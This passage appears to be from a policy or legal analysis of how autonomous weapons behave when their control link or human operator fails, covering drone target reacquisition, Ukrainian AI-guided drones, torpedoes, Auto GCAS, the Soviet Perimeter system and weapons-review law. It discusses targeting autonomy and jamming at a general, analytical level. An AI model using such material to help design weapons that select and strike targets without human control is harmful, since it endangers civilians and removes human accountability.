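Reacquisition is the hardest response to classify because a person has chosen the target but the machine has to decide which object it is. Suppose the example drone's operator approves a truck as a target, the link fails, and the truck drives under some trees. A truck then comes out on the other side. The drone is carrying out the operator's choice if this is the same truck, but otherwise it has selected a target that nobody chose, and the operator can't see the mistake because the link is down.

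How likely that mistake is depends heavily on time. If a vehicle moves at speed $v$ and the drone loses track of it for time $t$, it could be anywhere within a distance $vt$ of where the drone last saw it. The possible area is a circle:

$$A = \pi (vt)^2$$

At 10 metres a second (36 kilometres an hour), the truck could be up to 200 metres away after 20 seconds, anywhere in a circle of about 0.13 square kilometres. After five minutes, a delay 15 times as long, it could be up to 3 kilometres away, and the circle would cover about 28 square kilometres, 225 times the area.

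A larger circle matters because it contains more trucks. Suppose, for illustration, that there is on average one lookalike per square kilometre, scattered at random, and that the software cannot tell any of them from the right truck. If it picks one of the candidates in the circle at random, its chance of being right is

$$P = \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda}}{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the average number of lookalikes in a circle of that size.

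| Time out of sight | Possible distance | Possible area | Chance of picking the right truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 50 m | 0.008 sq km | more than 99% |
| 20 seconds | 200 m | 0.13 sq km | 94% |
| 1 minute | 600 m | 1.1 sq km | 60% |
| 5 minutes | 3,000 m | 28 sq km | 4% |

These figures depend heavily on how dense the traffic is. With ten lookalikes per square kilometre, the chance after 20 seconds falls from 94% to 57%. With one lookalike per ten square kilometres, it is still 33% after five minutes.

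Good software would do better than picking a truck at random. It could start with the direction the truck was travelling, or look for a dent or an unusual load. Roads also narrow the search, since a truck that stays on one road is somewhere along 6 kilometres of it after five minutes, but other trucks use the road too. A building is much easier to find again because it doesn't move, and the time out of sight affects only who may have gone in or out.

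The software's criteria for matching a target therefore matter more than whether its makers call the function reacquisition. If the software looks for the specific truck the operator chose, and gives up when it cannot tell that truck from others, the operator's choice still decides what the drone hits. If it accepts any truck of the right type near the right place, the drone is searching for a target profile in a smaller area than usual. A time limit would help keep the two cases distinct, but it would have to depend on the target's speed. At 20 metres a second, the circle in which the truck could be reaches 0.13 square kilometres after 10 seconds.

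### Torpedoes and radar hunters

Submarine crews have long used weapons whose links can break. The American Mark 48 torpedo unspools a wire as it travels. According to NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship systems command, the wire carries updates on the target's movement to the torpedo and data back to the submarine. Lockheed Martin's *5 Fast Facts About the MK 48 Heavyweight Torpedo* (2025) states that if the wire breaks, the torpedo switches to "fully autonomous homing".

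When a Mark 48 torpedo loses its link to the submarine, it loses information as well as supervision. According to The Tides of History's *Advanced Capabilities U.S. Mark 48 Torpedo* (2024), it is immune to most decoys and countermeasures while the submarine controls it. Without the link, it depends on its own sonar.

Lockheed Martin's phrase doesn't settle how to classify the weapon. If the wire breaks when the torpedo is already closing in on the ship the crew chose, the torpedo is continuing that attack. But the Royal Australian Navy's *Mark 48* describes a torpedo that runs a programmed search after launch, with or without the wire, and can attack again several times if it misses. If a second ship is nearby, the torpedo's software may determine which of the two it hits. A 1907 treaty already deals with torpedoes that miss.

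Radar-hunting weapons can lose their target in a different way, because the enemy can switch the radar off. Sari notes that the Harpy, an Israeli weapon of this kind, breaks off its attack if the radar stops emitting. That is a cautious response to a lost lock, but the Harpy would be autonomous even without a lost-link mode. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, reports a different account from the manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, which stated in 2015 that a person is always in the loop when its systems acquire targets and that the loitering mode does not exist in current systems. The company's own promotional material, however, described the Harpy as loitering for hours and attacking radars autonomously.

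Two of the Harpy's successors, the Harop and the Harpy NG, have both an approval mode and an autonomous mode. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that in approval mode an operator can abort an attack until a few seconds before impact and send the weapon back to loitering. The autonomous mode seems to be reserved for attacks on air defences. Making such a weapon hunt for targets after it loses its link would take only a small addition, a rule that switches it from approval mode to autonomous mode when the signal disappears.

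### Finishing a pilot's attack in Ukraine

Jamming has made terminal guidance very attractive to both sides in Ukraine. Usually, much as in Lipa's attack, a pilot flies the drone most of the way, marks a target on the screen and lets the software steer the last part. In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026), Ukraine's defence ministry describes a similar switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach.

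Underdog, a module made by the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, shows how quickly the distance has grown. Early modules could fly the last 400 metres of an attack using a function the company calls "pixel lock", and by summer 2025 they could fly the last 2,000 metres. The New York Times watched a test in which an unarmed drone repeatedly chased a car whose driver was trying to shake it off. The drone closed in every time, but it was daylight, the car was alone, and the drone never lost sight of the car, so it did not have to reacquire it. When the pilot turned the drone towards the van he was sitting in, the software gave him the option of locking on to the van.

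The number of such drones has risen from a small base. In 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, out of nearly 2 million drones the country built that year, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Kateryna Bondar estimated in Breaking Defense (2025) that the military wanted AI guidance in at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million. The military probably fell well short of that. NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules by the end of the year, but The New York Times reported that drones under full human control were still far more abundant.

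*Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes a source close to the company who said that the Bumblebee's software identifies possible targets and a human operator chooses among them. Trench Art, a military newsletter, dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 on short-range drones and to 2026 on medium-range ones.

The best-known figures for how much this helps come from CSIS, whose researchers interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. They report that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. At those rates, the average number of drones a unit would need for each success falls from between five and ten to fewer than two, which fits CSIS's statement that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine.

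But the figures are rough. CSIS describes the improvement as three to four times, while its ranges imply three and a half to eight. A strike could count as successful if it landed within a "reasonable radius" of the target. Many results are impossible to check, because the jamming that cuts the control link usually cuts the video too. One maker of targeting software told The Christian Science Monitor in 2024 that crews could not always confirm strikes visually where electronic warfare was heavy.

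Soldiers have been less enthusiastic than manufacturers. A captain in Ukraine's 13th Khartia Brigade and other technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. A drone pilot named Bohdan, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw" and handled moving vehicles badly. These complaints are compatible with CSIS's figures. An expert pilot with a clear signal may well beat the software, but the relevant comparison is with an average pilot who has just lost the video feed.

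### Drones that look for their own targets

In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* judged that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target, but two drones make that judgment less certain.

The first is the V2U, a Russian attack drone. Ukraine's military intelligence service reported that it can "autonomously search for and select targets", according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). A person can also control it remotely over a mobile phone network, and it can probably navigate through jamming by comparing the ground with stored images. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who has examined captured V2Us, estimated in May 2025 that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 a day.

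Beskrestnov also described an attack by seven V2Us in the village of Velykyi Burluk that month. In his account, the drones detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a nearby market, formed a circle and dived. Long War Journal suggests that if the drones did pick these targets, their software may have misclassified civilian vehicles as military ones, or the Russians may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because Ukrainian troops often use them. But the account comes from the Ukrainian side, and an observer on the ground cannot see whether someone was choosing the targets over the phone network. The account is therefore weaker evidence about who chose the targets than about the danger the V2U poses to civilians, for which it is good evidence.

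The second is the Hornet, a medium-range attack drone from Perennial Autonomy. A defence source told Rozouvan (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of them against targets inside Russia in about three months (*Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). Most of those strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The defence publisher Janes lists the Hornet as having a system for "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement".

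Accounts of the operator's role conflict. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and let AI direct them on to military targets as they find them (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). On that description, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon. But Shumlianskyi (2026), in *American Hornet*, drawing on media reports and Russian examinations of wreckage, writes that the software labels detected objects on the operator's screen and the operator decides which to attack. Rozouvan's source on the Bumblebee also said that the company does not support fully autonomous target selection or engagement.

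Both descriptions could be accurate if the Hornet waits for an operator while it has a link and finds and attacks targets by itself when it doesn't. It would then be a real version of the example drone, though none of these accounts describes such a mode. According to Shumlianskyi, a Hornet typically locks on from 300 to 500 metres away and can dive at up to 200 kilometres an hour. If an operator picks the truck, the drone acts alone for roughly 5 to 9 seconds, during which a truck moving at 10 metres a second travels less than 100 metres. If the drone searches for trucks itself, it might fly alone for more than an hour. Shumlianskyi also mentions cases in which a Hornet changed its target and attacked infantry, but does not establish whether the operator or the software made the change.

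Reports of the Hornet's success need similar care. A Russian Telegram channel that studies Ukrainian drones put the Hornet's success rate above 80%, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. Russians may not see the Hornets that crash on the way, though they have little reason to exaggerate the drone's success. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research institute, counts 130 medium-range strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in southern and eastern Ukraine in May 2026. Dividing that count by the number of Hornets launched would not give a reliable success rate, because the count covers a different period and region and includes only strikes that analysts could assess.

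In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian specialist explains that an operator can guide a drone to the target's area and that, if the link then fails, the drone can start searching for the target and identify it on its own. The specialist warns that an error on a long solo flight could endanger friendly forces or civilians. This search is reacquisition if the drone is looking for one particular object, but if it will accept anything of the right type, the drone chooses the target and the operator has chosen only the area.

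### When the enemy sets off the fallback

By jamming the link, the enemy can often decide when a weapon enters its lost-link mode. The operator enables the mode before take-off, but a Russian soldier with a jammer may determine when it begins and roughly where the drone is at the time.

The fallback determines what an enemy gains by jamming the link. If the example drone goes home when it loses its link, jamming protects the target. If it continues to a truck the operator has approved, jamming achieves little. If it starts a search, it may attack anything nearby that matches its target profile. A unit that jams the drone to protect its own vehicles, unaware of this search mode, could then endanger a civilian van on the next road. An enemy who knew about the mode could jam the drone near decoys, or where a mistaken attack would do the drone's owner the most political damage.

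Jammers tend to be close to what they protect. The New York Times reports that they became standard around valuable targets such as command bunkers and artillery positions. A short-range drone is therefore most likely to lose its link near the end of its flight, when the pilot may already have picked a target. Terminal guidance can then steer the drone to that target without the machine having to choose one. On a longer flight, the link may fail well before anyone has seen a target, leaving the drone with no chosen target to continue to.

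Designers can also make the link less likely to fail. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio noise cannot jam, although the cable can break, as a torpedo's wire can. The Hornet's control signals share some frequencies with Russian military radios, and Shumlianskyi notes that a Russian unit trying to jam them may disrupt its own communications. RSIS found that by mid-2026 Russian jamming had not kept pace with Ukrainian drones. These measures keep a human in contact for longer, so the fallback is used less often.

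### Continue or disarm?

The military argument for continuing is that anyone with a jammer can defeat a weapon that returns home whenever it loses its signal. Jamming stopped the first two drones sent to Lipa's warehouse, and the third succeeded because it did not need the link. CSIS's figures suggest that jamming stops drones often enough to change how many an army needs.

But this argument supports some responses much better than others. In a 2015 CNAS talk in Geneva, *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, Scharre pointed out that drones without communications could still strike fixed targets that people had approved in advance, as cruise missiles do. He added that a person could approve new targets over a link as slow as a 1990s dial-up modem. He thought autonomous weapons might be desirable when there was no communication at all and a military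 wanted to hunt moving targets or let an unmanned vehicle defend itself. The Ukrainian drones reduce that need further, because they can now chase a moving vehicle that a pilot picked before the link failed.

The argument for disarming is that nobody can correct a mistake after the link fails. The operator may have learned that the targeted truck is an ambulance, or that friendly troops have reached the road, but can't tell the drone. Losing a drone can also cost much less than it once did. The Air Force lost about $4.5 million when its Predator shut down its own engine, while one analyst estimates that a Hornet costs less than €5,000. But an army whose drones disarm whenever they are jammed can't use them against targets the enemy protects with jammers.

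Disarming has its own risks. A drone that falls with its warhead intact can hurt whoever finds it, and the enemy can study one that lands in good condition. Russian specialists took apart a damaged Bumblebee and reported on its electronics. Makers therefore have a reason to prefer self-destruction to a soft landing, and the Hornet has a programmable self-destruct mode.

A sensible default would be for a drone that loses its link to continue to a target that a person has chosen. If it lost track of the target, it would search briefly, then disarm or return if it couldn't find it. For the example drone, that means removing the area search from lost-link mode and keeping the rest. This would preserve much of terminal guidance's usefulness against jamming. But a drone that reached a supply road 100 kilometres behind the front without a link would have to ignore trucks that no operator had seen.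 Ukraine, which is short of soldiers and depends on stopping Russian supplies, may not accept that. The US Air Force faced a similar choice with LOCAAS, an American loitering weapon. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a loitering weapon it could not control at all times, and this was one reason LOCAAS was cancelled.

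## What if the operator is unconscious, dead or out of reach?

A radio link is only useful if the person at the other end can act. Pilots faint, supervisors fall asleep, and an attack may kill a national leader before any order goes out. A weapon can detect a lost link and start its fallback, but it may detect nothing unusual if the operator collapses while the link stays up. Makers who want it to respond in that case have to decide what counts as a sign that the operator can no longer act.

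### A jet that pulls itself up

The clearest case of a military machine taking over from an incapacitated person is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. The US Air Force fielded it on the F-16 in 2014 and the F-35 in 2019, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. The software predicts the jet's path from its position, altitude, bank angle, speed, heading and weight, as The War Zone's *Watch a Computer Save this G-Stricken F-16 Pilot from Certain Death* describes. It compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. The recovery begins the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*.

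Shapiro writes in *Point of Recovery* that the system warns the pilot and, if the pilot does nothing, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it into a climb at five times the force of gravity. It hands control back once the jet is on a safe path. Space Daily's *NASA-Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot In Fourth Confirmed Rescue* reports that the system locks the pilot's controls during the recovery, though Defence Blog mentions an override.

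In May 2016 a student pilot in an Arizona Air National Guard F-16 passed out in a turn of more than 8 G. The jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet while the instructor called over the radio for the student to recover. By Shapiro's account, the student was less than four seconds from death when the jet's ground collision avoidance software pulled it out of the dive. The Aviationist published the cockpit footage that September in *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016). The student would almost certainly not have woken in time, since such a blackout lasts 12 seconds on average and the pilot needs another 15 to recover (The Aviationist, *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers*, 2025).

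The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system, Auto GCAS, with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. A 2022 Air Force count, cited by The Aviationist, lists only aircraft: 12 F-16s and three F-22s, which implies at least 15 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports that Lockheed Martin accepts only one of the F-22 cases. In one of the disputed cases, the system sounded a warning and the pilot, who had lost track of the aircraft's height and attitude, recovered it by hand. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will begin installing the system on two types of jet.

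For a few seconds, an F-16 in a recovery is fully autonomous in flying, but not in attacking.

Auto GCAS also avoids two problems that a weapon would have. It responds to the state of the aircraft, so it doesn't need to detect whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or staring at something on the ground. The pilot's intent is also rarely in doubt, since almost no pilot wants to hit the ground. Its designers still ranked "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, so that pilots could fly low and use their weapons without the software taking over too early.

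A system that tries to detect incapacity can get it wrong. Garmin's Emergency Autoland, a civilian system, lands a small aircraft when the pilot can't. On 20 December 2025 it switched itself on after a Beechcraft Super King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado, and it landed the plane near Denver. It sent air traffic control an automatic message that the crew was incapacitated. But according to Dir.bg's *Автопилот за пръв път приземи самолет без човешка намеса*, both pilots were conscious, had put on oxygen masks and had decided to let the system finish. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* quotes the plane's owner, who said the pilots were ready to take back manual control.

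The mistaken message did no harm, because landing was sensible either way. The same mistake could be dangerous when the aircraft is able to attack, because a pilot who has fainted and a pilot who has decided not to fire both give no command to fire. Software that treats a lack of input as incapacity, and incapacity as permission to attack, could override a pilot's decision to hold fire.

### Adding weapons one step at a time

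Suppose engineers give an F-16 additional software that works only when the pilot stops responding, and at first it only protects the jet from missiles. Some of that protection is still just flying. In February 2026, Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works acknowledged an experiment in which AI aboard a test jet evaded a simulated missile, according to a Defense One report carried by AIAA (2026). Neither dodging a missile nor releasing flares to draw it away applies force to anything.

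If the jet fires an interceptor at the missile, it has selected an object and applied force to it with no human involved, which makes it an autonomous weapon on the standard view. It is a fairly benign one, since nobody is inside the target and there is a good reason not to wait for the pilot to recover. A missile at 1,000 metres a second covers 27 kilometres in the 27 seconds that an average blackout and recovery take.

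If the same interceptor also fires by itself while the pilot is awake, the jet already carries an autonomous weapon with a human on the loop, and the blackout only removes the human's supervision. The American exemption for supervised defensive weapons assumes an operator who can override them, so it would be hard to apply to a mode that works only when the pilot can't respond.

Now suppose the software also completes attacks. If the pilot launched a homing missile before fainting, the fainting doesn't change that attack. A harder case is a pilot who picks out a bunker but blacks out before releasing the bomb. If the software then drops it, this still isn't an autonomous weapon, because an autonomous weapon both selects and engages the target, and here the pilot selected it.

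A reader might reasonably still be uneasy about such a jet, because pilots sometimes line up an attack and then abandon it, so picking a target is not the same as deciding to hit it. The makers could require the pilot to hold down the release button until the bomb leaves the aircraft, so that the attack would be cancelled if the pilot's hand went limp.

Finally, suppose the software looks for new targets, such as any radar that matches a stored profile. This change makes the jet an autonomous weapon for offensive purposes, because no person has chosen the particular radar it attacks. Under the capability test, the label applies from the day engineers install the software, even if no pilot ever loses consciousness while flying the jet.

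Small Wars Journal (2026) describes six modified F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base that fly with autonomy software added to their ordinary avionics. A single switch changes between human and machine control. The aircraft are meant to gather flight-test data, and a pilot on board can override the software. An unconscious pilot can't, so if such software ever controls weapons, its designers will have to decide what it does with them when the pilot stops responding.

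### When the link works but the human doesn't

Fighter pilots are also starting to command drones that fly alongside them. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* describes a demonstration in which an F-22 sent an MQ-20 drone commands to fly patrols and carry out tasks against airborne threats. If the F-22's pilot passed out, the jet's radio could keep exchanging routine messages with the drone, in which case a fallback that starts only when those messages stop would not start.

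The drone's next action would depend on its last order. If the pilot had told it to attack one particular aircraft, it would be attacking a target chosen by a human. If it needed approval for each target, it would wait without attacking. But if the order was to patrol an area and attack any threat it found there, the drone was already selecting targets by itself. Losing the pilot would remove the person who could call it back, but would not change how the drone is classified.

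Human units can handle this through mission command. As Hepworth and colleagues describe it, a leader sets out an operation's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and subordinates use their initiative when no further orders come. They note that machines satisfy some principles of mission command only in certain contexts. A human wingman whose leader stops answering can ask what is wrong and turn to the next officer in the chain. A drone could do something similar if its makers gave it a rule for detecting that its commander had stopped responding. Somebody else could then take over, because the link still works.

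A sleeping supervisor is a more ordinary version of the problem. If the operator of the example drone falls asleep in approval mode, the drone doesn't attack, but in veto mode people may die because it attacks every vehicle it selects.

Under most definitions, the drone is autonomous in veto mode whether the operator is alert, asleep or dead. In the American directive, "operator-supervised" describes how designers built the weapon, so the label still applies when the operator is asleep. Human Rights Watch's 2012 definition is an exception because it took the quality of supervision into account, and a sleeping operator provides no supervision.

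Makers could copy a device used on some trains, which applies the brakes if the driver stops pressing a pedal or button. If the drone's operator had to confirm their presence every 60 seconds, a dozing operator would leave it unsupervised for a minute at most. After a missed confirmation, the drone should switch to approval mode, because lost-link mode would give an unsupervised machine even more freedom. On a ship under missile attack, switching the guns to approval mode could be fatal, so an alarm and a second supervisor would be better.

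Pressing a button shows that someone is awake, but not that they are following events. Automation bias affects alert people too. S. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, compares watching a machine that does very little to watching grass grow, and expects people to lose their sense of being in charge. In *Meaningful Human Command*, a chapter with the same title as Hepworth and colleagues' paper, Devitt suggests compressing the uneventful stretches so that the supervisor sees a shorter account of what changed. This might suit a drone that spends weeks at sea, but it would do little for a gun crew that faces a single minute of danger without warning.

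### The Soviet dead hand

The most extreme plan for an incapacitated commander is Perimeter, a Soviet nuclear system often known as the Dead Hand. It was meant to get the order to retaliate through even if an American strike killed Soviet leaders before they could give it. They began to fear such a strike in the late 1970s, according to an interview with the journalist David Hoffman on Daily Kos (2009).

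Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, gave an early public account of the system, based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it and with American officials. In a crisis, the General Staff would send part of the launch codes to a special radio station. If the station's equipment then detected both a loss of communications with the General Staff and nuclear explosions nearby, it would form a launch order and transmit it to rockets carrying radio equipment. These would fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting signals that fired the nuclear missiles without any action by the local crews.

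*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book on Russia's arsenal, gives three conditions for retaliating without a direct order from the supreme commander:

- the equipment confirms that communication with the supreme commander has been lost;
- sensors record nuclear explosions on national territory;
- the supreme commander has authorised this kind of retaliation beforehand.

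The accounts broadly agree that somebody in authority had to enable the system in advance, but they disagree about whether a person also had to act at the end.

Blair wrote that a small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* reports that designers originally planned an automatic launch unless a stop order arrived in time, but planners rejected this because they might be unable to halt the sequence. In that account, a person at a command centre has to order the launch. Hoffman similarly writes that the Soviets considered full automation, then put people in a bunker as a safeguard. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* includes a description of launch authority passing to whoever is on duty there, whether a minister or a 25-year-old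 junior officer.

Two Soviet insiders gave contradictory accounts in the same collection of interviews. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records a conversation in which Viktor Surikov said that he and his subordinates had designed an automatic trigger with seismic, light and radiation sensors. He said his superiors approved it, but Marshal Akhromeev rejected it and it "was never realized". Vitalii Kataev, a former adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee, described a system in which sensors would launch the command rocket once leaders had unblocked it, according to *Dead Hand Revealed* (2010), a blog summary of his interview.

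The evidence suggests that the system kept a human at the last step. Surikov was well placed to know whether anyone had built his design, although his account comes from the interviewer's notes, not a transcript. The book chapter relies heavily on a later book by Blair, so it is less independent than it looks. Blair reports that in a Soviet exercise on 13 November 1984, a communications rocket relayed a launch order to an intercontinental missile, which then flew to a test range. The exercise doesn't settle the question, because it was a test of the relay. The General Staff had activated the system at the start, and no nuclear explosions triggered the test.

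Even Blair's version may leave the crew some control, because they can refuse to carry out their mechanical steps if the launch cannot happen without them. But a crew that has trained to follow a procedure, and knows only that the line is dead and the ground has shaken, has little basis for deciding to refuse. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in much the same position.

A fully automatic Perimeter might not have counted as an autonomous weapon. Such nuclear missiles fly to targets that planners have stored in advance, so people would have selected every target and the machine would have decided only whether and when to fire. The chair's reading of the Geneva text would exclude that system, though the disputed phrase about the "moment of engagement" would have included it. A definition built around choosing targets can therefore leave out a machine that decides whether to launch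 nuclear missiles, even though it's hard to think of a graver decision to leave to a machine.

A serious argument for Perimeter was that assured retaliation gave leaders time to think. A leader who received a doubtful warning of attack could activate the system instead of launching at once, and cancel if the warning proved false. But the system depended on sensors correctly detecting an event that had never happened, when the people best able to correct them might be dead.

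### Letters to the living

Britain prepares for the same disaster with handwritten letters. Each new prime minister writes one to the commander of each of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines, and it stays in a safe on board. The commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government and killed both the prime minister and a chosen deputy. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one of the checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The prime minister can reportedly instruct the commander to retaliate, hold fire, join an allied navy or use their own judgement. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

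The letter only states what a dead leader wanted, and several living people must then act before a missile leaves the submarine. They can look for signs of life on shore, wait another day, or disobey. If the accounts of a human crew are right, Perimeter also relied on living officers to act on a leader's earlier permission, which made it closer to the British arrangement than its nickname suggests. The United States has relied on something similar. Blair wrote that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

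The submarine crew have far more time than a jet pilot or drone operator, because their boat is hidden and they can still retaliate a week later. When a decision can wait this long, the incapacity of the person responsible is a reason to find someone else to make it rather than give it to a machine.

### Can a commander decide in advance?

Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", a written instruction for autonomous machines that people can't supervise at the time, because events move too fast or too slowly or contact is lost. Its model is the advance care directive, in which patients set out what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. The control directive would describe the machine, the terrain and weather it can handle, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, who is responsible for what, and which records the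 machine must keep.

Before anyone signed a directive, the commander would rehearse with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts, slowing fast operations down and speeding slow ones up until a person could follow each decision. Devitt's less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners and torpedoes sent to disable a ship. Devitt argues that if a particular use of an autonomous weapon is justified, a directive should set out the justification and make someone answerable for it. The chapter doesn't make a case for using such weapons.

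The obvious objection is that patients consent to what happens to their own bodies, while a commander decides what happens to other people, such as those under the example drone, who haven't agreed to anything. Devitt considers a related objection, that commanders aren't putting themselves at risk by signing, and replies that they risk legal blame and moral injury, the lasting distress of having caused a wrong. Those risks give commanders a reason to be careful, but they don't supply the missing consent, so such a directive's authority has to come from somewhere else, such as military law.

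Medical directives emerged in the 1970s largely so that patients could refuse unwanted treatments such as tube feeding. A document that barred a drone from certain actions without a human, such as attacking near a clinic or firing more than once, would be a closer parallel than one that authorised it to kill.

The other half of the objection, that commanders can't know the circumstances in advance, applies to patients as well. Devitt cites a wealth of evidence that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and earlier conversations seldom cover what actually happens. Devitt's answer is that people can restrict a machine to a small set of functions, and that the machine can't revise the agreement. The first point is a good one for a torpedo in open sea. The second is also a drawback, because a doctor who reads an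 outdated directive can see that the patient's situation is different from the one it describes, whereas the drone will follow its instructions past the clinic unless they mention clinics.

Some medical safeguards apply well here. Doctors and courts give more weight to a directive when the patient was well informed and had discussed it repeatedly with experts. Similarly, Devitt argues that a commander who signs on the basis of partial or misleading information can't be properly responsible for the result. By these standards, ticking a box before take-off would not be an acceptable way to enable a lost-link mode.

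Medicine also relies on surrogates, trusted people who decide for a patient using what they know of the patient's wishes. A surrogate may be the most useful idea to copy for an operator who has fainted or fallen asleep. The example drone's link still works when its operator collapses, so the first line of its directive could name the person who takes over and require the drone to hold fire until that person answers.

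## What does the law of war require of a weapon that may begin to act alone?

Military law can let a commander decide in advance what a drone may do when it is out of contact, but it also limits that decision. The main limits come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 applies before a weapon enters service, and Article 57 applies to the planning and conduct of an attack. Neither mentions lost links or unconscious pilots, so lawyers must work out how these general duties apply to a weapon that acts alone only when something goes wrong.

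### Reviewing a mode meant for emergencies

Under Article 36, a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A review limited to the example drone's approval mode would not meet this standard, because the drone can also attack when its link has failed.

According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a reviewer only has to be satisfied that the weapon is lawful in its normal or expected circumstances of use. This limit is sensible, since soldiers can misuse almost anything and no reviewer could foresee every misuse. But the drone's makers might argue that lost-link mode needs no review because the drone normally has a working link.

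The argument fails because "expected" is broader than "usual". Makers who write software to handle a lost link plainly expect some links to fail. Similarly, inspectors check the emergency slides on airliners even though they are hardly ever used.

The reviewers can judge each of the drone's modes separately. They could clear approval mode and forbid lost-link mode, or allow lost-link mode only over open sea. To clear lost-link mode at all, they would need to know how the drone behaves without a link. The ICRC considers a weapon unlawful if people cannot understand, predict or explain its behaviour, and compares using such a weapon to firing blind.

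States must also review a weapon again if a modification alters its function or effects. An update that added a new type of lorry to the drone's target profile would change what it attacks in lost-link mode, even if operators noticed no difference in approval mode. Reducing the delay before the fallback from 30 seconds to 2 would matter too, because a hill that briefly blocked the link could then set off a search for targets.

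Unlocking a mode is a harder case because the software stays the same. If the reviewers examined and approved lost-link mode, a unit that unlocks it needs no new review. If they approved the drone on the understanding that the mode would stay locked, unlocking it changes the drone's function as much as new software would.

The enemy can also make a review out of date. Suppose reviewers approve lost-link mode expecting it to make one attack in a hundred, and the enemy then starts jamming nearly every flight. That mode might now make most of the attacks. The ICRC applies the duty of fresh review to modified methods of warfare as well as modified weapons, so a force that comes to rely on lost-link mode arguably needs a new review. Regular reviews would catch such a change more reliably. At a 2016 expert meeting summarised in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a speaker said that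 lawyers periodically reviewed the American counter-rocket gun.

Article 36 binds only the parties to the protocol, which do not include the United States or Türkiye. In March 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) reminded delegates in Geneva that weapons reviews are already a legal obligation under Article 36. According to a United Nations transcript of the 4 September session, Türkiye said that each state would conduct the reviews in the Geneva text in line with its own obligations. It added that joining the consensus did not mean it recognised the text's requirements as customary law, the rules that bind states through general practice.

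### Checking the target and calling off the attack

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check that its targets are military objectives. They must also take feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to minimise harm to civilians. An attack must be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) describes most of the protocol's rules on the conduct of hostilities as customary law, which would make them binding on the United States too.

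Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the object's legal status, and confirming that this particular object is the one about to be hit. When the example drone's operator approves a truck, a person can do all four tasks. In lost-link mode, the operator has decided beforehand that military trucks are lawful targets, and the drone does most of the rest.

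The duty to verify a target lasts until the attack. Sari cites the British manual's example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation using it moves elsewhere. Under the Norwegian manual, attackers who lose sight of a person they mean to attack must identify that person again. That rule concerns people, but the same reasoning applies to a drone that loses sight of its target truck under trees.

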